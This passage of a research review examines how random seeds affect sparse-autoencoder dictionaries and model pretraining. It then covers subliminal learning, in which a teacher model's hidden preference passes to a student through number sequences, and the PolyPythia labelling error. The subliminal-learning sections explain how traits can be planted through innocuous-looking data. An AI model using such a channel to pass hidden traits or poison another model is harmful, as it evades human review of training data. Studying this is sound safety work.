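Gerasimov and colleagues also switched latents off and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. They switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in activity, but switching off the unstable latents still did much less damage. At the average rates in the table, four unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent, so their rarity doesn't explain the result. But the damage is averaged over ordinary text,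 so a latent for a rare medical term could have little effect on it and still matter a great deal to someone studying medical answers.

The same procedure found almost no stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights, over a wide range of cosine cutoffs. Whether latents reappear across seeds therefore distinguishes trained from untrained networks, which auto-interpretability scores often fail to do. Latents on random networks may fail to reappear partly because they tend to detect single tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 16,384 latents can't cover them all, and each run may cover a different selection.

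### What 75 percent and 30 percent measure

These two studies do not show that GPT-2's dictionaries are two and a half times as reproducible as Llama's. Averaging the reappearance probabilities gives the share of the anchor's latents that have a match in a typical other run. This also compares two runs at a time, so the number of runs is not the problem.

The matching rules differ, however. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors, so they count two latents with similar decoder vectors but quite different encoder vectors as a match, while Paulo and Belrose do not. The Llama SAEs also had eight times as many latents, took their input from a different part of a larger network and were trained on different text. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time between the two setups, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from each.

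Other studies report an average cosine similarity, which can't be converted into a share of matched latents. With an average of 0.73, every latent might pass a cutoff of 0.7, or half might have perfect counterparts while the other half have a similarity of only 0.46.

Some comparisons that appear to test the effect of initialization don't vary it. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that it had initialized every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. They suspect that earlier success at matching Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs on PaliGemma 2, a model for images and text, with a different seed and data order. The two runs' decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.93 at the same index, and over 99.5 percent of latents found their best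 match at their own index. With independent random initializations, this would happen for about one latent in 16,384. Both runs therefore almost certainly began from the same dictionary. If so, the result shows that data order matters little, but it doesn't test the effect of the initial vectors.

### Width, sparsity and the activation function

Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlap less across seeds. Other results mostly agree. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-latent SAE five times and matched 93.3 percent of its latents on average. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8 percent of latents at a width of 512, 87.0 percent at 4,096 and 54.5 percent at 32,768, although its widest SAE also had twice as many active latents.

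The effect of dictionary width on stability varies between models. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share of unstable latents rose from 6 to 47 percent. At layer 7 of GPT-2, the same change lowered it from 8 to 5 percent.

The choice of activation function also matters. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2:

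| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The ReLU SAE is very reproducible but leaves 16.7 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8 percent for the TopK SAE of similar sparsity. Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but makes the dictionary less reproducible.

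In *Position*, a paper arguing that the field should prioritize consistent dictionaries, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M. TopK was among the most consistent types, with an average matched cosine of 0.80. For each type, they searched over training settings and kept the settings with the highest agreement across three runs. Many latents in their ReLU SAE hardly ever fired, which lowered its average. The ranking of ReLU and TopK may therefore depend on tuning as much as on the activation function.

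### Agreement comes long after the loss settles

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (ICML 2026), Liu compared SAEs trained from different seeds on a small transformer built for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss, which most people use to decide when an SAE has finished training, stopped improving by epoch 20. At that point, decoder vectors from different seeds were no more similar than those of random dictionaries. For TopK SAEs, the average best-match cosine similarity then kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the null baseline of about 0.30.

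The ICML abstract *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in runs with limited compute, the loss looked converged while decoder similarity was within 1.5 percent of the null. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do lagged behind.

This fits the experiments with frozen dictionaries, in which rotating random vectors slightly was enough to get most of the reconstruction. If dictionaries close to many different random initializations all reconstruct well, we can't tell from a flat loss curve whether training has moved a dictionary far from its initialization. A researcher who stops training when the loss flattens may be interpreting directions that a second run with a different seed would not reproduce.

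More training evidently reduces the dependence on the seed but doesn't remove it, so differences between seeds don't show that published dictionaries for language models were trained too briefly. Arithmetic modulo 113 has only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so 1,000 epochs come to roughly 13 million examples. Paulo and Belrose used billions of tokens, and their dictionaries still overlapped by only 42 percent. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8 percent, while the stable share kept growing slowly.

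Liu also found that, with enough training, dictionaries of very different widths on Pythia-410M ended at 4.3 to 4.7 times the null. These ratios are higher than 2.44, but the null is lower in a space of 1,024 dimensions, probably a little over 0.1, so the cosines themselves would be around 0.5 or 0.6, below the small transformer's 0.73.

Agreement between seeds can also be temporary. When Liu's training procedure replaced dead latents with new ones, the average cosine similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below that of ordinary training. Such procedures often build the new vectors from inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, so two runs may have agreed for a while because their replacement latents started out similar.

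### The start may select among real directions

Two runs could disagree because there are more real directions than latents and each run finds a different subset. In *Iterative Atom Refinement*, Christie, Moscoso and colleagues (2026) prove how a random start can select among directions in a simple algorithm. The algorithm keeps one unit vector, picks the observations most closely aligned with it, replaces the vector with their average (rescaled to length one), and repeats.

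A small version shows the amplification. Suppose there are four perpendicular true directions, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and each observation is the sum of two of them, which gives six observations. A random start happens to have cosines of 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43 with the four directions. Its inner products with the observations are:

| $a+b$ | $a+c$ | $a+d$ | $b+c$ | $b+d$ | $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
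| 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The top three all contain $a$. Their sum is $3a+b+c+d$, which has a cosine of 0.87 with $a$ and 0.29 with each of the others. One round has increased the lead of $a$ from 0.10 to 0.58. In a large dictionary, the directions that accompany $a$ vary much more from one observation to the next, so they nearly average out and the vector ends up close to $a$. If the vector had started slightly nearer to $b$, it would have ended up at $b$.

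Christie and colleagues prove that, with high probability, three rounds are enough to isolate the direction closest at the start. The proof assumes perpendicular directions and data that contain every possible combination exactly once. Each of the $K$ directions is equally likely to be isolated, so finding all of them takes about $K(\ln K+t)$ independent starts for a probability of at most $e^{-t}$ of missing any. For 100 directions and a 5 percent risk, that is about 760 starts.

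An SAE's latents train together and compete to explain the same activations, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But the independent case is a useful benchmark. If each of 100 latents in a run converged independently to one of 100 real directions at random, a latent would have a 63 percent chance of a counterpart in a second run. With 400 real directions, the chance would be 22 percent. So an overlap of 30 percent is compatible with every latent in both runs matching a real direction.

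Some GPT-2 latents are clearly more likely to reappear than others, which would not happen under equal odds. Differences in how often directions occur in the data can explain this. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on artificial data with 800 true directions, divided into groups, some much more common than others. A group that occurred twice as often received about 2.6 times as many latents, and the SAEs recovered its directions better. On Pythia-160M, matched latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 across runs, while the most frequent ones reached 0.96. The word fragments that Gerasimov and colleagues found among unstable latents fit this account, since English has thousands of fragments and an SAE has room for only some of them.

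Frequency is only part of the explanation, though. Paulo and Belrose found that quite a few latents without counterparts fired more often than latents that appeared in every run.

Having more latents than true directions doesn't guarantee agreement either. In another of Song and colleagues' tests, SAEs with 160 latents recovered 80 true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreed with one another only at 0.77. With the extra latents, several could match the same true direction about equally well, and different runs learned different versions.

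### The start may select one of many equally good bases

Runs can also disagree when nothing is missing from either dictionary. Suppose a network represents compass direction in a plane, so that its activations $(x,y)$ are spread evenly around a circle of radius one. Dictionary A has four latents with the decoder vectors $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and its encoder vectors are the same. Its code is

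$$\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(y),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-y)\big).$$

Because $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and likewise for $y$, the reconstruction is perfect. Dictionary B has the same four vectors rotated by 45 degrees and also reconstructs every point perfectly.

Dictionary A has latents for north, east, south and west, and dictionary B has latents for northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest, so both would look interpretable. For the point $(1,0)$, A uses one latent at strength 1, while B uses two at strength 0.71. For the point $(0.71,0.71)$, B uses one latent and A uses two, at the same strengths. Averaged over the circle, the code entries add up to $4/\pi\approx1.27$ in both dictionaries. Neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty favours one of them, so which one training finds depends on the initial vectors.

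The nearest cosine between A and B is 0.71, which just passes the usual cutoff. The match can be worse in more dimensions. With eight latents in four dimensions, the highest cosine between the two dictionaries can be as low as 0.5. A matching test would then count no latents as shared, although the two dictionaries span the same space.

The ambiguity depends on the data. If the activations lay only at the four points north, east, south and west, A would need one latent to represent each point, with a total activation of 1, and B would need two, with a total of 1.41. The sparsity penalty would then favour A regardless of the initialization.

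Gerasimov and colleagues think something like this happens on GPT-2. The unstable latents of a run effectively used about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also accurately captured the unstable latents of another run. A classifier trained on one run to recognize unstable latents by their decoder vectors worked nearly as well on new runs.

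They then built artificial data with 80 unrestricted directions and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If those latents had only rotated within the plane, far more should have reappeared, because 20 latents spread around a plane would nearly always include one within 45 degrees of any direction in it, which is close enough to pass the cutoff. Many of the learned latents probably mixed the plane with directions outside it.

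Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent on GPT-2 arises in this way, and their evidence on subspaces doesn't rule out selection. A space of 450 dimensions covers more than half of GPT-2's dimensions. If the directions for word fragments all lay in that space and each run learned different fragments, the space would be just as reproducible. A sharper test would check whether a few latents from one run can jointly replace a latent found only in another. Latents for north and east can replace one for northeast, but if a run has missed the fragment "Tro", no small group of its latents should be able to replace the "Tro" latent from another run.

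### Pooling several runs

If each run learns only a selection of the available features, there is good reason to combine dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder vectors of several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. They initialized a new SAE with these vectors and trained it for only about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

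Its average auto-interpretability score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary SAE. Its top-1 probing score was also slightly higher, though the difference was within the noise that Chanin measured. It did slightly worse on two tests that switch latents off, but Chanin's audit found those tests unreliable.

An SAE initialized from the 16,384 vectors with the *lowest* reappearance probabilities did worse than one with a random start and the same short training. Learned directions are therefore not always a better start than random ones.

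The extra training pushed some latents of the best pooled dictionary back toward directions that rarely reappear across runs. Those directions must help with reconstruction, even though each run learns different ones. If the rotation account is right for them, pooling more runs would only add more directions in the same plane, and describing the plane as a whole would make more sense.

### Other text, same function

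Changing the training text usually changes a dictionary more than changing the seed does. GPT-2 dictionaries of 12,288 latents shared about 55 percent of their latents when they were trained on the same web text from two different seeds. Dictionaries with the same seed, and therefore the same initial vectors, shared 29 percent when trained on two different broad collections of text and 6 percent when one collection consisted of simple children's stories. Part of this is to be expected, because a dictionary can't learn a latent for legal citations from children's stories.

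Some comparisons change both the initial weights and the text samples. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) used the seed to set both for its SAEs, and the training results were similar for two seeds. This is a harder test than changing the initial weights alone, but if the results had differed, it would have been unclear which change was responsible.

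A dictionary's overall behavior may vary less between seeds than its individual latents do. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trained dictionaries on the vectors that Qwen3.5-2B uses to choose its next word, and collected the words that each dictionary grouped on either side of a contrast such as "bug" versus "insect". A dictionary trained from a new seed recovered 72 to 75 percent of the words on which two other runs agreed. This figure overstates the stability of the full groups because it excludes words on which those two runs disagreed.

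In a more extreme case, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026, *PHYSSAE*) trained three SAEs with 512 latents on each of 18 networks that solve physics equations. The average matched cosine between runs was only 0.35, and 1.5 percent of latents had a matched cosine above 0.7. Random dictionaries in 128 dimensions would average about 0.27, so these agreed only somewhat more than chance. Training may have been too short, since 600 epochs at their batch size is only about 1,200 gradient steps.

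For each physical quantity, such as the position of a shock wave, Patil and colleagues picked the latent that tracked it best and removed that latent's contribution from the network. The effect on the solution was more concentrated in space than when they removed a principal component. On average, 80 percent of the effect fell within 32 percent of the domain for latents and within 59 percent of the domain for principal components. They conclude that this localization is stable even though the latents are not.

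That conclusion goes further than the evidence. They describe the localization as stable across seeds of the *physics networks*, whereas the unstable latents come from different seeds of the SAE. They put the spread below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their main results list spreads from 0.11 to 0.33. The procedure also picks the best of 512 latents in every run, which could find a well-localized latent in many different dictionaries. Function may plausibly survive a change of latents, but testing this would require repeating the removal with each SAE seed on the same network.

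### Can consistency be trained, and is it needed?

Song and colleagues respond to the pessimism about seeds by arguing that SAEs can learn consistent dictionaries across them. They also argue theoretically that two SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if both reconstruct their data perfectly with exactly $k$ active latents, each code can be recovered from its reconstruction, and the data are rich enough.

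The guarantee for $m$ latents with $k$ active uses a set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ codes, which is 940,800 even for 16 latents with three active. Their TopK SAEs recovered the true dictionary in that case with an average cosine of 0.97 from only 50,000 examples, so the condition is stricter than necessary. But the guarantee also assumes perfect reconstruction, which a real SAE never achieves, and the number of codes required for 16,384 latents is impractically large. The theorem therefore shows that sparsity can determine a dictionary, but not that it does so in a language model.

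Other researchers change the training. *Aligned Training* (2026) forces the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to equal one, which leaves fewer equivalent solutions. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised agreement between seeds throughout training. Gerasimov and colleagues instead gave more weight to directions in which activations vary little, which made the dictionaries more reproducible but their reconstructions much worse.

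A consistency score is evidence about the network only if the runs start from independent initializations. If every run froze its decoder at the same random draw, the decoders would agree perfectly but contain nothing learned. The score is more convincing if the same method yields a low score on an untrained network.

Another reply is that consistency isn't needed. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues accept a single run for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured stability. In their experiments, a language model rated the similarity of latents' descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs, so unmatched latents usually differ in meaning too.

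Seed dependence matters more for some claims than for others. If someone finds a latent for sarcasm and shows that strengthening it makes the model sarcastic, the result holds even if a dictionary trained from another seed has no such latent. A claim that the model has no latent for deception is much weaker, because a different seed might have produced one. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, which requires training at least two dictionaries.

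## Comparisons of models that share a seed or share data

Testing whether a network's own initialization matters requires pretraining a second network, which takes far more compute than training a second dictionary. Researchers therefore mostly use a few public collections of small models or train small models themselves.

### Four combinations of weights and data

The cleanest design varies the initial weights and the training data independently, so that a pair of networks can share both, only one, or neither. The data can differ in content or only in order. Suppose a similarity score is 0.9 for pairs that share both initial weights and data order, 0.6 for pairs that share only the initial weights, and 0.5 for pairs that share only the data order or neither. Sharing the initial weights then adds 0.4 when the data order is also the same, but only 0.1 when it isn't. Someone who compared only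 the pairs that share both with the pairs that share neither would see a drop of 0.4 and couldn't tell what caused it.

Most comparisons "across seeds" can't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order, because one seed usually sets both. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) had to separate the two in their own training framework for *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*. If one random generator supplies first the weights and then the data order, even widening the network can change the data order, because drawing more weights uses more random numbers.

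*PolyPythias* (2025), the best-known public collection of models trained with different seeds, adds 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Its standard runs change the initial weights and the data order together. At the 160-million-parameter size, it also includes "weight-seed" models, meant to change only the initial weights, and "data-seed" models, meant to change only the data order. According to EleutherAI's model card for *pythia 160m seed1*, these variants are for studying the two influences separately.

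### A preference passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning gives an unusual test of whether two networks share internal quirks. A researcher gives a language model, the teacher, a preference, say for owls, and has it write thousands of number sequences. A second model, the student, then trains on these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before training, although the sequences contained only numbers.

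Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. They also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions a small step of training on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever inputs produced those outputs.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through an idealized case with a single training step, and a simplified version shows why the start matters. Let $p$ be the model's preference for owls and $n$ one of its outputs on number prompts. The teacher takes a small step of size $\varepsilon$ that raises $p$, so its weights move by $\varepsilon\nabla p$. This also changes its number output, by $\varepsilon\,\nabla n\cdot\nabla p$. The student now takes a step of size $\eta$ to match that number output, so its weights move by $\eta\varepsilon(\nabla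 n\cdot\nabla p)\nabla n$. Its preference for owls therefore changes by

$$\eta\varepsilon\,(\nabla n\cdot\nabla p)^2\ \ge 0.$$

The link between numbers and owls appears twice, once in the teacher and once in the student. When the two links are the same, their product is a square and can't be negative, even if the link makes no sense.

A student with different weights has its own gradients, $\nabla n'$ and $\nabla p'$, and its preference changes by $\eta\varepsilon(\nabla n\cdot\nabla p)(\nabla n'\cdot\nabla p')$, which can have either sign. Suppose the teacher has $\nabla p=(1,0)$ and $\nabla n=(1,1)$, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$. Its number output rises by 0.1. A student with the same gradients moves by $(0.05,0.05)$ and gains 0.05 in preference. A student with $\nabla p'=(1,0)$ but $\nabla n'=(-1,1)$ moves by $(-0.05,0.05)$ and loses 0.05. Real models have many outputs, and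 if the dot products of the number and preference gradients are unrelated between two networks, the gains and losses should roughly cancel.

The theorem guarantees a direction for models that share an initialization, but it doesn't rule out transfer between models that don't. Two such models could have learned the same association from similar text. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives the example of a model that loves cats and writes more nines because people say that cats have nine lives.

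The "shared initialization" in the theorem means the weights from which the teacher and the student both begin fine-tuning. In experiments on language models, those are pretrained weights, not random ones. Two models that began pretraining from the same random weights but saw their data in a different order have different weights by the time fine-tuning begins, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

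Starting two models from the same weights is not enough to produce strong transfer between them. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that transfer between a teacher and a student from the same pretraining checkpoint was weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, although the two models started from identical weights at every checkpoint.

### Evidence that a shared start is needed

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely failed when teacher and student had different base models. Several later experiments had similar results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals in both directions between OLMo and Qwen and concluded that no transfer occurs. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students were trained on answers to unrelated instructions from a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters. This improved letter counting in a student built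 on the same Qwen model, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for its control.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) predicted, in a toy setting, that transfer would fail between models with different initializations. It measured the overlap between the teacher's signal and the direction that would change a student from another initialization. The overlap was zero or less in every case, and the students performed at chance, as predicted. But the rule that transfer works within one initialization and fails across two did not hold up when the paper tested it at larger scale.

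Hadley and Gultepe argue that the shared quirks are mostly meaningless. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if learned associations carried the preference. They conclude that the teacher and student need a shared start, because two networks can share meaningless connections only if their weights are very close at the start.

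The noise result is good evidence that meaningless shared structure can carry a preference from teacher to student, but weaker evidence that only such structure can, because Hadley and Gultepe never tested a teacher and a student with different starting weights in this experiment. Giving the two models different noise would have been a more direct test. The noise might also have made the models easier to change by fine-tuning.

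### Transfer without a shared start

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran nearly the full two-by-two design. They fine-tuned teachers on prompts such as "My favorite animal is the", had them write number sequences, and trained each student on 10,000 filtered sequences. They measured the probability each student gave to the teacher's animal on 50 new prompts. Control students trained the same way on numbers from a model without the preference.

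Their main statistic is the share of students whose probability for the animal exceeded that of *every* control. By chance, this share would rarely have exceeded 2 to 6 percent, depending on the row. The gains below are percentage-point increases in probability over the matched control, and include only students that exceeded every control.

| Family | Initial weights | Pretraining data | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
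|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same model | Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| | Same | Different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| | Different | Same order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| | Different | Different order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo | Same model | Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| | Same | Different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| | Different | Same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| | Different | Different corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |

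Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared initialization. It was well above chance in every row. It also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, and between Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters, which can't share initial weights because their layers have different sizes.

How much sharing initial weights helps depends on the model family. Among Pythia models trained on the same text in different orders, it raised the proportion of successful students from 19 to 47 percent and their median gain from 0.8 to 6.0 points. Among OLMo models trained on different text, it made no difference to the proportion of successful students, and their median gain was slightly lower. Sharing the text seems to have helped the OLMo models more than sharing the initial weights did. The two families aren't fully comparable, though, because their training data differed in different ways.

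Small differences between rows mean little. Each percentage pools many teachers, animals and training settings, and the tests were built to detect whether transfer exists at all. The medians also leave out the students that failed to beat the controls, which were the majority in every row with different initial weights. The strongest results across Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. (The control students suffered similar damage without acquiring the preference, and training barely affected language ability in OLMo.)

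These numbers make the earlier failures less surprising. If each attempt between two models had an 18 percent chance of a clear effect, six attempts would all fail about 30 percent of the time. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports six such attempts. It compares students with the untrained base model rather than with a student trained on neutral numbers. In one attempt, an OLMo student chose dogs in 13.2 percent of answers, up from 11.9 percent before training, which could be a small effect or noise.

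*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar contrast in larger models. It trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while the Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting used one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap.

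Tang and colleagues also tested how simple the signal is by replacing the teacher's sequences with independently drawn numbers, keeping only how often each number tends to come first. Students from the teacher's own base model still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Pythia is also the family in which a shared start helped more, so a simple signal evidently doesn't guarantee that two networks will respond to it in the same way.

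A second experiment by Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teacher-student pairs built on the same model. The student generated ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But the probabilities included the one for "bear", so the training signal partly exposed the preference. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the training signal eliminated almost all transfer from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence about hidden quirks than the one with numbers.

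### The PolyPythia labelling error

Tang and colleagues had planned to use the released weight-seed models for the row with different initial weights and the same data order. EleutherAI described these models on its release page as differing from Pythia-160M only in the seed for the initial weights, but the saved checkpoints do not match that description.

At step 0, the weight-seed models have different random weights. The length of the difference between their weights and Pythia-160M's, divided by the length of the weight vector, is about $\sqrt2$, as expected for two independent random vectors of equal length. But by step 1, something had reset the randomly initialized weights to exactly Pythia-160M's.

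A second check showed that the final models descend from those step-1 weights. The embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, has spare rows that belong to no token. Training text never uses these rows, so only weight decay changes them, and it shrinks them without changing their direction. In all three weight-seed models, every spare row at the end of training had a cosine similarity above 0.999999997 with the same row at step 1.

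The released models aren't exact copies of Pythia-160M. The Adam optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, and the first gradient seems to have come from the discarded step-0 weights. The learning rate at that step was zero, so the weights didn't change, but the gradient stayed in those averages and altered the next update. Tang and colleagues predicted this altered update for one set of parameters, and the prediction matched the saved checkpoints with a cosine similarity of 0.997.

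| Models compared with Pythia-160M | Advertised difference | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| weight-seed 1 to 3 | Initial weights | One early gradient in the optimizer's memory |
| data-seed 1 to 3 | Data order | Data order |
| seed 1 to 3 | Both | Both |

In a further discrepancy, the data-seed models do not share data orders with the standard models of the same seed number, although they were supposed to. Comparing data-seed 1 with Pythia-160M is still a valid test of data order, but comparing it with seed 1 does not isolate the effect of the initial weights, because the data order differs too.

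### Which conclusions the error affects

The most clearly undermined comparison is in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, by Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026). They score a training example by how far its gradient step moves the network toward its final weights. In Pythia models, literature scored relatively well early in pretraining, and scientific and technical text scored better later. To check how robust this pattern was, they compared the weight-seed models with the data-seed models. The results were highly consistent across the weight-seed models and varied somewhat more across the data-seed models, so they suggested that data order may matter more than the initial weights.

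That suggestion no longer has support, because the weight-seed models all had the same initial weights. The comparison shows only that a new data order changed the results somewhat more than a slightly disturbed rerun did. This problem does not affect the main finding of Nishida and colleagues. They also saw the shift from literature to science in the standard PolyPythia runs, which do change the initial weights. The one exception was a run at 410 million parameters that was already known to be faulty.

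The error also doesn't affect other work that used only the standard runs, such as *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025). But those runs vary the initial weights and the data order together, so the paper's results can't be attributed to either one alone.

Tang and colleagues avoided the problem by pretraining new models. Two had new initial weights and the original data order. They also retrained Pythia-160M with its original initial weights and data order, perhaps the most useful control in the study. Transfer between this rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models that share initial weights but not data order. The rerun used eight GPUs instead of 32, which changes the order in which rounded numbers are added and so slightly changes the results. These differences can grow over 143,000 training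 steps.

This changes how to read the drop from 97 to 47 percent in the Pythia results. The 97 percent comes from pairs with identical pretrained weights, and retraining with nothing changed on purpose may produce about as large a drop as a new data order. The mislabelled models support this, because by the end of training their weights were about as far from Pythia-160M's as the data-seed models' were. A two-by-two comparison therefore needs a plain rerun as a baseline.

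Software can also affect the results. Another rerun used a newer version of the training program, which lowered the learning rate on a different schedule. The resulting model's subliminal learning improved much less during pretraining. The new models with different initial weights were also trained on different hardware from the released ones, so comparing the two sets doesn't fully isolate the effect of the initial weights.

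### How long a seed stays detectable

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, show that untrained transformers already predict some tokens far more often than others. They fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters. If its predictions were spread evenly, each of the roughly 50,000 tokens would be the top prediction in about 0.002 percent of cases. Instead, one token was the top prediction in 4 to 6 percent of cases with one seed, and a different token was in 5 to 10 percent with another. The bias was far weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, where no token exceeded 0.09 percent.

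The cause is a kind of averaging. Functions like ReLU never output negative numbers, so the outputs for two unrelated inputs have something in common. Their cosine is about $1/\pi\approx0.32$ instead of 0. An untrained attention layer then roughly averages over the $T$ tokens of a sequence, which keeps the common part and divides the squared length of the rest by $T$. The cosine between two unrelated sequences becomes

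$$\frac{1/\pi}{1/\pi+(1-1/\pi)/T}=\frac{T}{T+\pi-1},$$

or 0.98 for 128 tokens, which matches what they measured. Almost every sequence thus ends up pointing in one direction, and the random weights determine which tokens that direction favours.

The SeedPrint test checks whether traces of a model's initialization survive training. It feeds the same random inputs to two models and picks out the entries of the final hidden vector that are unusually high on average in both. For each of these entries, it computes the correlation between the two models' values across the inputs, then checks whether the correlations are higher than they would be for unrelated random numbers.

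In one experiment, four small models were trained from different seeds on the same text in the same order, about 10 billion tokens. Each trained model matched its own initialization, with p-values between $4\times10^{-10}$ and 0.0006. Comparisons with the other models' initializations gave p-values between 0.035 and 0.43, above the threshold of 0.01, so they were correctly counted as non-matches. The seed was therefore still detectable even though the models shared their training data.

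However, even a tiny effect can produce a tiny p-value. With 10,000 inputs, the correlation between unrelated entries is typically only about 0.007, so the test can detect correlations far too small to matter for most purposes. Li, Tong and colleagues describe the surviving correlations as weak.

They also report matches for models fine-tuned from LLaMA-2 on up to 500 billion tokens. These models started from pretrained weights, so the tests show that descent from LLaMA-2 remains detectable but provide no evidence about LLaMA-2's own random seed. The signal weakened with very long training. The p-value was about $10^{-100}$ after 1.8 billion tokens, 0.0005 after 48 billion and 0.002 after 500 billion, though these models also differ in what they trained on.

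Suzuki and colleagues tested whether a model's seed can be detected in the text it generates. They pretrained billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, had them continue a million web pages, and trained a classifier to tell which of three models wrote each text. The classifier's accuracy was 39.9 percent when only the initial weights differed and 46.1 percent when the data order differed too, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. A simpler classifier that only counted word pieces did nearly as well, and it was more accurate when the data order differed than when the initial weights did. The seed therefore seems to affect text mostly by slightly changing word frequencies.

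Models became harder to tell apart as training progressed from 10 billion to a trillion tokens, whether they differed in initial weights or in data order.

Fehlauer and colleagues measured how much the next-token predictions of PolyPythia models with different seeds disagree, and found that this depends on model size. The predictions first became more alike, as all the models learned how common each word is, and then quickly diverged as the models began to use context. After about 2,000 steps the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they started. For rare words, the models disagreed more at the end of training than at initialization.

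### Why both findings can be true

*Transformers Are Born Biased* reports a lasting fingerprint, while *Natural Fingerprints* reports one that fades. Both found traces of the initial weights at 10 billion tokens, so their results could only conflict later in training. Nobody has applied SeedPrint to a model with a known random seed after a trillion tokens of training.

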